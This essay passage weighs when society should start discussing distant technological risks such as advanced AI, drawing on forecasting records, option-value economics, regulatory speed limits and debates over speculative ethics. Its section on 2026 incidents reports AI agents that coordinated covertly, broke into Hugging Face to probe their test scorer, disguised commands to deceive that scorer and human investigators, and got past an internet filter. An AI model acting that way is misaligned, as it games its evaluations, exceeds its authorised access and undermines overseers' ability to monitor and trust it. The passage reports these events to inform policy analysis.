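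More often, she argues, concern grows gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. In 1976 a report by the United States National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory that certain gases destroy ozone. Bans followed, but smaller groups had already been worried and investigating. The Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, came after a few scientists had raised the alarm despite opposition from colleagues. Even the bombing of Hiroshima did not produce immediate agreement on how to respond. Three days later Japan had not surrendered, and the United States bombed Nagasaki, though Grace admits she doesn't know that history well.

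Her cases suggest that V may be a gradual change rather than a single date. A few people start talking on weak evidence, and D runs while the evidence builds up. But she chose cases in which many people did become cautious. The experts who warned about leaded petrol in 1925 were also early and right, yet the phase-out took another half-century to begin. Grace herself writes that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. Her reply is a good answer to the claim that people will do nothing until it is too late, but a weaker answer to the worry that they will be slow.

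### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) could exploit software flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from this test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

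METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR also found that in about 7% of the records it examined, agents had disguised one command as another. They were trying to deceive the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records, so agents that disguised their commands better could delay V.

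Other cases soon came to light. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that the breaches happened during badly configured tests going back to April. *'Warning shots' for AI* (80,000 Hours) lists later attacks by agents on a German wiki, a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site, none of which caused significant damage.

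The first political reactions came within weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes two bills that members of Congress introduced in late July. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down, and one of its sponsors, Ted Lieu, cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason. The FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to order a shutdown. Employees had also petitioned for AI development to be paced, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the petition "very important". But when reporters asked him whether Hugging Face had come up in his meetings in Washington, he said "not really".

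The companies went further than Congress. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

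On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) links this to a pause in all other training and testing of the company's most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

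On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

### What the events of 2026 can settle

Much of this fits Hanson's expectations. The failures came while the damage was still small, and they happened in real systems that investigators could examine. Companies changed their plans within weeks. AI progress as a whole has also looked fairly smooth. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, and its September 2026 data insight estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's newest released model, GPT-6 Astra, is close to that trend. But Hanson's 2022 observation that no current system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup"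 now fits current systems poorly. The seven hundred agents that attacked a company to fool a scorer did nothing close to mounting a coup, but their attack was organised and their operator had not authorised it.

His opponents can point to how little time there was and how few of the measures were binding. Eleven weeks after the break-in, the main political result was an accord that nobody can enforce. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, and Anthropic's breaches began three months before the company disclosed them. In September, after the August pause, another OpenAI agent got around its controls. The industry and the government did not reach agreement either. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

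Yudkowsky predicted this continuing disagreement, and Grace described the growing concern, so the events do little to show which of them is right. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, from a fire alarm, which would convince people that AGI is near. The break-in was a warning shot. Someone can take it very seriously as a failure of control and still believe that AGI is fifty years away.

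These cases also don't show whether later failures will be as visible or as mild. 80,000 Hours notes that nobody knows what a similar swarm would do to a bank or a hospital. The organisation was already convinced of the danger before the incident, having ranked loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but its point is still valid.

The events are also a poor test of waiting, because METR and Redwood Research, which carried out the investigation together, already existed to study such risks and had people who knew what to look for. Hanson could reply that he never wanted the number of such people to be zero. He told AI Impacts that a hundred people thinking about future problems in the abstract would probably be enough, and perhaps even ten.

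Hanson's forecast of at least a century looks weaker than it did in 2019, though nothing has refuted it. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. But the 2023 survey's date of 2116 for all occupations is still close to Hanson's forecast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) concludes that the evidence has not settled whether the year's excitement is another cycle of hype. If the date is around 2050 and progress stays smooth, a group that needs fifteen years for its response has until about 2033 to begin. If AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, with an average wait of 25 years, the group has a 46% chance of being too late even if it begins today.

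## What is learnt by waiting, and what waiting risks

If a group can safely delay public discussion for years, it can start now or wait for part of that time. Hanson's argument for waiting depends only partly on smooth progress in AI, and most of it would apply to any new technology. He told AI Impacts that people gain knowledge and money by waiting, so anyone who wants to start early has to show that the problem is an exception, for instance because a choice made now has unusual leverage.

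When Hanson spoke in 2019, nobody could say how an advanced AI system would be built, how it would fit into the economy, or on what terms people would buy and use it. He thinks useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. In his view, it would have been silly to ask people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy, and just as silly for them to found a field of study on nuclear war for their descendants to inherit. Hanson would wait to build up a field until shortly before anyone needs it.

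The example proves only that a thousand years is too early. Hanson accepts that a field takes time to build, and he objects to people who start ten or a thousand times too soon. That objection is little help to a group that needs fifteen years to respond and thinks the problem may be twenty-five years away.

In his 2022 post, Hanson put more weight on control. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. To plan for a worse failure, people would need to know how AIs do the tasks where losing control matters. Hanson wrote that such detail "has usually been the key to controlling past systems". The history of encryption partly supports this. The SIKE algorithm looked like a good replacement until researchers studied it closely enough to break it. But Shor identified the danger in a proof that required no detail about a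 working quantum computer, so detail may matter more for choosing a remedy than for recognising a problem.

At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $8 million set aside today becomes about $21 million in twenty years. If the remedy still costs $8 million, the fund covers it more than twice over. If the technology has spread and the remedy costs $40 million, the fund covers about half. The argument for letting savings grow also applies only to money, since a researcher who does something else this year can't save that year's work for later. And because talking about a problem usually costs far less than fixing it, the growth of savings is a weak reason to postpone discussion, and Hanson's point about knowledge is a stronger one.

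### How well people see twenty years ahead

People learn most by waiting when they are bad at foreseeing a problem, so it matters how well long-range forecasts have done. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that we can learn very little from past exercises. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Few exercises included a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, to judge the forecasts against, and often nobody had planned to check the forecasts at all.

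Many forecasts were also too vague to check. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or wider use of several ordinary ones. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to check, and it was slightly too high, as the actual figure was about 370.

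Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) published a better test of 25-year forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They scored answers that Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

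Tetlock and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists (people who had worked on the subject professionally) averaged 0.034 over the three periods, and the others averaged 0.057. On borders, the specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092 for the others), and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with each additional year as they did on nuclear weapons.

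So some people could see something of the world 25 years ahead, but the evidence is thin. Only three of the candidates (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' lead depends on very few events. Most participants rushed through the nuclear questions in about an hour. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all the answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects with known causes to give forecasters a reasonable chance. People forecasting the effects of a machine that doesn't exist have nothing to study comparable to Pakistan's nuclear programme, which specialists could already study in 1988.

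Forecasts about technology itself have a messier record. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) commissioned Arb Research to score predictions made at least thirty years ahead in the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would study documents on the screens of their phones, and that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

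Most of these predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally filled in an average from the same writer's dated ones. Only 18 predictions had a definite date, concerned what technology could do, were hard to guess when the writer made them, and turned out clearly right or wrong. Eleven were right. Some of the marking is questionable too. A reader of Karnofsky's post objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would arrive much sooner than in fifty years, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

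Scorers can differ much more than that. According to one often-repeated count, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 86% of the time. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked the list behind that count and arrived at 7%. Karnofsky cites two other projects that scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were true about as often as they were false, while those for 2019 were false almost three times as often as they were true.

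Luu found that famous futurists mostly predicted badly because they applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they hardly knew. People with better records knew their field deeply and had learnt from earlier mistakes. Luu picked these better forecasters from memory, so the comparison is not a fair test. Still, it fits the specialists' lead on nuclear weapons and Hanson's belief in the value of detail.

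| Forecasts | Years ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers (Tetlock and colleagues) | 5 to 25 | Specialists did better than others |
| Borders and secessions (Tetlock and colleagues) | 5 to 25 | Specialists had no advantage |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein (Karnofsky) | 30 or more | 32% to 47% right |
| Kurzweil on 2019 (Karnofsky) | 20 | 52% flatly false |
| *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (Karnofsky) | about 30 | About 45% right |

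This is most of the available evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made twenty or more years ahead, and little of it concerns harms. Karnofsky argues that forecasts about AI should be taken seriously even if only half of forecasts on hard questions prove right. He is probably right if "seriously" means discussion and research, but that hit rate would be a poor basis for spending billions on a single predicted harm. Poor foresight is also a problem for a group that prefers to wait, because the group has to forecast both V and R before it can say that waiting is safe.

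### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to value the knowledge gained by waiting before an irreversible project, such as building on wild land that nobody could later restore. A planner who expects to learn more about what the land is worth should be slower to build than one who only compares average outcomes. This is because waiting has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

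An example with invented figures shows how this works. A government can approve a technology now or wait a few years. If it approves now, the country gains 10 in those years. After that the technology brings a further gain of 30 if it is benign, which has a 60% chance, or a loss of 40 if it is harmful, and by then nobody can withdraw it. Approving now is worth

10 + 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 40 = 12.

A government that waits gives up the first 10. If it learns in the meantime whether the technology is harmful, it approves it only if it is benign, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If it learns nothing and approves anyway, waiting is worth 18 − 16 = 2. The option value is the difference, 16. A planner who ignored learning would compare 12 from approving now with 2 from waiting, and approve at once.

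This result holds only if the decision is irreversible and learning is reasonably likely. If the government could withdraw a harmful technology as soon as it learnt the truth, avoiding the loss of 40, approving now would be worth 10 + 18 = 28 and there would be no reason to wait. If waiting has a chance p of settling the question, it is worth 2 + 16p, which exceeds the 12 from approving now only when p is above 0.625. A government that expects the question to be still unsettled in five years should not delay.

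More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive even when the average outcome stays the same. Suppose the later gain is 50 instead of 30 and the later loss 70 instead of 40. Approving now is still worth 12, but waiting and learning is worth 30. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) derives the same effect for companies deciding whether to adopt AI, and adds the option of a small trial. A trial keeps the later choice open and builds skills that a company doesn't get by waiting. In this model, a trial is better than waiting exactly when those skills are worth more than the trial costs. Tewari works for a venture investor and offers a theoretical model, not evidence of how companies have fared. But the reasoning also applies to public discussion, which likewise takes few resources and may improve a later decision.

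### When delay cannot be undone

Approval was the irreversible step in that example. Letting a harm grow may be just as irreversible, which would be a reason to act early.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a precaution costs 8 today and would prevent a harm of 40, which otherwise has a 40% chance of happening. People who wait will find out whether the harm is coming. If it is, there is a chance q that the precaution still works, at the same cost of 8. Otherwise they are too late, so they save the 8 and suffer the 40. The expected cost of waiting is

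0.4 × (8q + 40(1 − q)) = 16 − 12.8q.

Acting now costs 8 whatever happens, so it is better than waiting only if q is below 0.625. (It is a coincidence that p had the same threshold.) At q = 0.5, waiting costs 9.6, so people should take the precaution today even though there is a 60% chance they will never need it.

On the timeline used so far, q is the chance that a response which starts at V will finish before R. Public discussion can raise it without committing anyone to the precaution. If people have already argued about the remedy and settled who would carry it out, D will be shorter once the harm appears. Say that discussion costs 1 and raises q from 0.5 to 0.8. Discussing now and acting later then costs

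1 + 16 − 12.8 × 0.8 = 6.76,

less than either acting now or waiting in silence. The table repeats the calculation with a smaller chance of harm.

| Choice | Expected cost if the chance of harm is 40% | Expected cost if the chance of harm is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution now | 8 | 8 |
| Wait in silence (q = 0.5) | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Discuss now, act later (q = 0.8) | 6.76 | 2.44 |

At 10%, the discussion costs slightly more than it is worth, because people bear its cost whether or not the harm is real. The result also depends heavily on how much the discussion raises q. In the 40% case, discussion is better than taking the precaution at once only if it raises q above about 0.70. A debate that hardened opposition to the remedy could lower q, and quiet work by specialists might raise q as much as public discussion would, for less money.

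There seems to be no simple rule for whether the prospect of learning more should make people more or less cautious today. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that it can do either, depending on the shape of the decision maker's payoffs. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied the case of pollution that builds up over time in a 2000 paper. Expecting to know more gives people a reason to pollute more now, because they can adjust later, but also a reason to pollute less, because that leaves them more room to adjust. For one standard family of preferences, the second reason outweighs the first only if people are not very averse to risk (a relative risk aversion below one), and economists often assume a higher figure. The case for polluting less is stronger if people also can't remove the pollution afterwards.

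Robert Pindyck, also in 2000, compared two kinds of irreversibility. A government can't recover the money that it and its industries spend complying with a regulation, which is a reason to wait. But it also can't recover an ecosystem that it has allowed to collapse, which is a reason to act. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of the possible losses, so theory can't settle a particular case without estimates. Discussion alone usually requires little unrecoverable spending.

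### What people learn only from use

Many harms are discovered only when people use the technology, whereas the worked examples assume that knowledge comes with time. Suppose a new drug seriously injures one user in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one such injury, while a million users would have about 100. A government that kept the drug off the market would learn nothing more about this injury. In the approval example, p would then be zero, and approving now, worth 12, would be better than waiting, worth 2.

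The government could learn about the injury with fewer people harmed by letting use grow in stages, with a thousand patients in the first year, ten thousand in the second and a hundred thousand in the third. By the end of the third year it would almost certainly have seen the injury, and about eleven patients would have suffered it.

Introducing a technology in stages helps only if its harm appears quickly. Doctors began giving the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women around 1940. Researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters until 1971. Giving it to more women would hardly have revealed the danger sooner, because the daughters had to grow up first.

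A long quiet period can also teach people less than they think. Take a technology with a 40% chance of being harmful, and suppose a harmful one causes a disaster in 5% of years. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful is

(0.4 × 0.95<sup>10</sup>) / (0.4 × 0.95<sup>10</sup> + 0.6) ≈ 0.29.

Ten quiet years have lowered the chance only from 40% to 29%. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows how such slow learning can lead a firm to continue developing a technology when a regulator with the same beliefs would want it to stop. When harms are rare and extreme, each stage that passes without disaster makes the firm slightly more confident, and that may be just enough for it to continue. A simple tax on research doesn't reliably prevent this, and in the worst case there is no limit to how badly society can do. Koh and Sanguanmoo would instead charge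 the firm a fixed fee, let it experiment freely up to a hard quota, and change the quota only when the regulator itself learns something.

Hanson's advice to wait until a problem has shown itself has a serious weakness. A decade with little harm is good evidence of safety if the harm usually comes in small accidents, such as car crashes, but it is weak evidence if the harm comes in rare, large ones, and by then the firm selling the technology may have more customers and more to defend.

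### A speed limit for new technology

Learning about many technologies requires both using them and waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how a regulator should handle this. In their model, a firm scales up a technology over a series of periods and can never scale it back. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at the start neither the firm nor the regulator knows which. A larger scale increases society's gain if the technology is beneficial and its loss if the technology is harmful.

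Both sides learn about the effects from scaling up (learning by doing) and from time passing at the same scale (learning by waiting). Learning by doing risks irreversible harm, while learning by waiting delays any benefits. The model also allows for cases like DES, in which a side effect appears only after enough people have used a product and enough time has passed.

The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator can't tell what else the firm has learnt. The firm also wants to expand more than is best for society, either because other people bear part of the harm or because it captures a disproportionate share of the gains.

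Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale in each period. The firm pays nothing below the cap and a prohibitive penalty above it. The cap may rise over time but never falls, and how fast it rises depends on what the regulator has learnt so far. The regulator sets the cap by working out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. In the drug example, the cap might rise from a thousand patients to ten thousand if doctors reported no injuries in the first year, or stay at a thousand if they did.

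The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how keen it is, so the regulator wants the policy with the best worst-case result across all the possibilities the model allows. Their first theorem shows that no scheme of taxes, subsidies or limits has a better worst-case result than the speed limit.

The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee society more than the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself, because the firm may know nothing beyond what the regulator knows. It then shows that the speed limit never gives society less. A firm may expand more slowly than the limit allows, but since it is keener on expansion than society is, it holds back only if it has had bad news or sees enough value in waiting for more news. Society would want it to hold back for the same reasons.

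Their second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A regulator may be tempted to change a policy that looked good at the start, and a firm that expects this will adjust its behaviour. For example, a scheme might charge the firm less as it gets closer to the cap, which encourages it to expand even after bad news. The regulator would then want to remove the discount. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy that both provides the best guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it.

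The model depends on strong assumptions. It has a single firm, so it leaves out races between companies and countries. The regulator can observe the scale and enforce a prohibitive penalty, and it starts with the same estimate of the danger as the firm. A cap also helps only if the firm would otherwise scale up more than society would like, not if it is too cautious, as the maker of an unprofitable vaccine might be. In AI, scale may also be a poor measure of what a system can do, and a cap on the wrong quantity would slow the technology without limiting the danger.

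Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider that going slowly gives people time to make the technology safer. In this version of their model, a harmful technology may become benign while researchers and lawmakers work on it, but this is harder at a larger scale. The best policy is still an adaptive speed limit, with a cap that allows for this work. In the terms used earlier, slower expansion moves R later while L runs.

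They also judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't clearly refute them, since the damage was small and people learnt from it. But three years without serious harm is weak evidence for their view if the harms to fear are rare and large, as they explained in an earlier paper.

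Other economists have studied the same two kinds of learning separately. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model, society learns about a technology's dangers at a pace that does not depend on how much anyone uses it. Slow adoption therefore does not delay learning, and the best path is gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. Joshua Gans instead assumes that society learns only by adopting the technology. Waiting then delays learning too, so faster adoption can be better, particularly if people can reverse it.

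For a real harm, people can often tell which assumption is closer to the truth. Toxicologists could study lead in animals and factory workers without waiting for millions of cars to burn it, so people would have learnt something from a delay in 1925. But they could hardly have learnt how cars would change towns without letting many people drive.

Even a speed limit designed to let people wait for knowledge requires some discussion beforehand. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the cap, who should decide and how to enforce it, and describe these as questions for democratic deliberation, which takes D years. If deliberation starts only when everyone can see the harm, the firm may already have expanded past the point where the cap should have been, and in their model the firm cannot reverse its expansion.

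## What early discussion can leave behind

When people debate a cap, a ban or a treaty years before anyone needs it, part of their work will be out of date by the time it is needed. For example, a detailed safety rule written before a machine exists may not fit the machine that is eventually built. But the people who argued over the rule will still know how to read a technical report and which ministry officials to contact.

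### Work that keeps its value

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work people should do early and which they should leave until later. He was writing about threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, but most of his reasoning applies to any distant problem.

His argument for working late is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its shape, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. He imagines someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI was not the main danger, that she worked on the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. She could have achieved more by working later, though her choice wasn't foolish.

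Public debate about a specific rule has the same weakness. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, a weapon that hardly existed. The diplomats had foreseen gas warfare but not the method the German army used at Ypres in April 1915, when it released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, written after the war had shown what gas could do, prohibited its use by any method.

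One of Ord's four reasons for working early is course setting. People heading in the wrong direction gain more by turning sooner. A public debate can change their course by steering research money towards a safer design before firms and careers depend on a dangerous one.

Early discussion can also leave behind self-improvement, by which Ord means any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. Officials and journalists who follow a debate can learn enough to judge later claims. This gain probably fades faster than a degree, because officials change posts and journalists move to other subjects.

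Early work can also produce growth, meaning more money or people later. For a while, recruiting people can do much better than investing money, and Ord thinks an early hour of recruiting might yield a hundred hours of work later. To turn one hour into a hundred over 25 years, a movement has to grow by about 20% a year. At 10% a year, one hour becomes about eleven, or fewer than three if growth stops after the first ten years. Ord expects growth to level off once a movement has reached the people most easily interested. He also warns that a movement that grows too quickly may change its core values or collapse. Publicity is an obvious way to recruit, but it also reaches future opponents.

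The final consideration is serial depth. Some research has to be done in stages, however many people work on it, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Laws and treaties also proceed in stages, since a parliament can't vote on a bill before someone has drafted it. Ord is least sure of this consideration. The examples he knows from business span a couple of years at most, which would hardly justify starting decades ahead. Treaties, however, can take much longer.

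Ord finds it "quite plausible" that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting is worth ten times as much now as later. If both are right, the best use of an hour today is worth about a hundred times the worst. He has no data behind these guesses. He also allows that some specific research has to come early, because it shows whether a danger is credible or makes the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

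The guesses also depend on how long people have. Ord used a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040 (2050 among leading researchers), which gave him 25 to 35 years. With twelve years, growth of 10% a year would produce a factor of three instead of eleven, and specific research would lose less by starting immediately. In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum recirculated the essay, in a copy from the Global Priorities Project, and asked whether people had divided their effort well since 2014. One reader thought people still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand. I know of no study that has measured either of Ord's factors.

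### How early is too early to build a field

Hanson's interviewers at AI Impacts made this kind of argument when they suggested that a field started now would train people, and that today's problems would share some parts with those of real AGI. Hanson replied with his example of people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war.

On specific research, Ord would agree with him. The value of building general-purpose capacity in the year 1000 is harder to judge. The university at Bologna traditionally dates from 1088, and universities later trained both the physicists who built the atomic bomb and many of those who tried to control it. But Bologna's founders taught law, and someone in the eleventh century who wanted to prevent nuclear war could not have known that founding a law school was a useful first step. That far ahead, preparing for a particular danger is no different from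 improving society in general, so knowing about the danger doesn't help people decide what to do.

80,000 Hours' *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something* defends a much shorter lead time. It accepts that an hour of direct work becomes more valuable as the critical moment approaches. But it imagines a memo in 2050 announcing that smarter-than-human AI will exist within five years. Governments would then want security experts, trusted advisers with concrete proposals, and well-run organisations, which nobody can create in five years. It therefore advises some people to start now if a breakthrough might come within the next 80 years.

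By Hanson's test, the time needed to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it. If building the field takes 25 years, a lead of 80 years is about three times too long, a much smaller error than the factor of ten or more that he objected to. The two positions are closer than the example of the year 1000 suggests, and differ mostly about dates. For someone who expects AGI around 2050, both arguments support building the field now.

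This, like the research behind the COVID-19 vaccines, is better evidence for building capacity than for public discussion. METR and Redwood Research needed funding and expertise far more than public debate to be ready for the Hugging Face break-in. Publicity does more for better international agreements on weapons, another item on 80,000 Hours' list, because governments have to defend agreements to voters.

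### Nordmann against speculative ethics

Nearsightedness affects what people can sensibly discuss as well as what they can research. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes how ethicists come to treat hypothetical scenarios as actual problems, which Nordmann calls foreshortening the conditional. A typical argument starts with something that might happen and ends with a duty. For example, if science could end ageing, the argument goes, anyone who objects to the research is as good as a murderer. People then forget the "if" and argue about a power nobody has.

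He objects partly because "ethical concern is a scarce resource". While philosophers debated machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already placing electrodes in patients' brains to treat tremor and depression, and few ethicists had studied the effects on mood.

One of Nordmann's examples comes from the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and according to the minutes, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that spelling out letters by concentrating hard is not an early stage of reading thoughts. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but much less absurd than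 Nordmann made it sound. He was right about the mechanism, however, because the implants detect a patient's attempt to speak rather than reading thoughts.

He also criticised Nick Bostrom, who had argued in 2006 that since nobody could rule out human-level AI by 2050, people should consider the possibility that someone would build it within fifty years. In Nordmann's view this reverses the burden of proof, because failing to rule something out doesn't make it likely. The logic is correct, but many forecasters now expect AGI around 2050, so a rule that kept the subject out of serious debate in 2006 would have prevented twenty years of preparation.

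Nordmann contrasts such scenarios with global warming. In that case, people first asked whether the trend was real, which they could investigate with present evidence, and only then looked for remedies. No one had to assume a scientific breakthrough. He still wants people to discuss new technology, but he would have them ask why they should now accept a particular promise rather than what the future will bring.

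### Replies to Nordmann

Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the worry about speculation is a distraction. If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, she argued, scientists would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would be impossible. She thought people should focus their concern where it does the most good, even if that means preparing for an unlikely outcome.

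Roache's standard is better than likelihood alone, but it doesn't always favour the remote scenario. Suppose a remote danger has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 2,000, while a present problem is certain to cause a loss of 10. The expected losses are 20 and 10, so the remote danger looks twice as important. But if a year of debate would reduce the remote loss by 1% and the present one by 10%, it would reduce the expected loss by 0.2 for the remote danger and by 1 for the present problem. Roache's standard then favours discussing the present problem, as Nordmann advises. It favours discussing the remote danger if a year of debate would reduce both losses by 10%. So a group that wants to discuss a remote danger needs to explain what the discussion would change.

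Other philosophers accept speculation but limit what it can support. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Sven Ove Hansson finds invented cases easier to justify in basic moral theory, where they can test whether a principle holds under extreme conditions, than in practical ethics, where they can distract from urgent problems. Armin Grunwald accepts speculation about future technology if people are clear about how little they know, but he would not call the result applied ethics. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School argues that studying idealised technologies can yield theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations.

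Quantum computing is an exception to that last rule. Nordmann distinguishes what the laws of nature permit from what people can build, and in 1994 nobody knew whether anyone could build a machine that broke encryption. Yet Shor's proof was enough to support a recommendation to prepare new encryption.

### Which questions suit which stage

The speculative approach has spread despite these objections. *The Historical Development of Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes how the field moved, in the late 2000s and 2010s, from reacting to mature technologies towards anticipating new ones. De Jong cites a 2018 review that counted 35 methods for such work, none of them dominant. Early discussion has left many methods behind, but that variety makes it hard to tell which of them help.

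De Jong proposes Ethics Readiness Levels to organize these methods. She holds that it is never too early to consider ethics in general, though particular questions can be raised too early. Her scale follows the nine Technology Readiness Levels, which NASA devised and European funding programmes now use.

| Technology readiness | State of the technology | What people can usefully discuss |
|---|---|---|
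| 1 to 3 | Basic research, up to a proof of concept | The promises people make, the assumptions behind them, and who has a say |
| 4 to 6 | Testing and prototypes | Particular devices and their likely consequences, as well as the earlier questions |
| 7 to 9 | Demonstration, then sale and use | Actual effects, in detail |

(Adomaitis, Israel-Jost and Grinbaum (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Artificial Intelligence*, use the same name for a separate four-level method for AI systems.)

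De Jong places quantum computing and quantum communication at levels 1 to 3, because in 2025 nobody had a prototype that could be scaled up. Quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make very precise measurements, is somewhere between the middle and the top of the scale. By her framework, people should be debating the consequences of sensors and the promises of computers. The academic literature does nearly the reverse, concentrating on what quantum computers and networks might do and neglecting sensors, although these are close to practical use. She suspects that compelling scenarios draw attention away from nearer problems. Nordmann made the same complaint before this field developed.

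She treats encryption as a possible exception. Governments are preparing for a machine at the bottom of the scale, and she thinks the severity of a breach may justify these preparations if expectations about the technology are realistic and well supported. She leaves the general conditions for such exceptions to further research.

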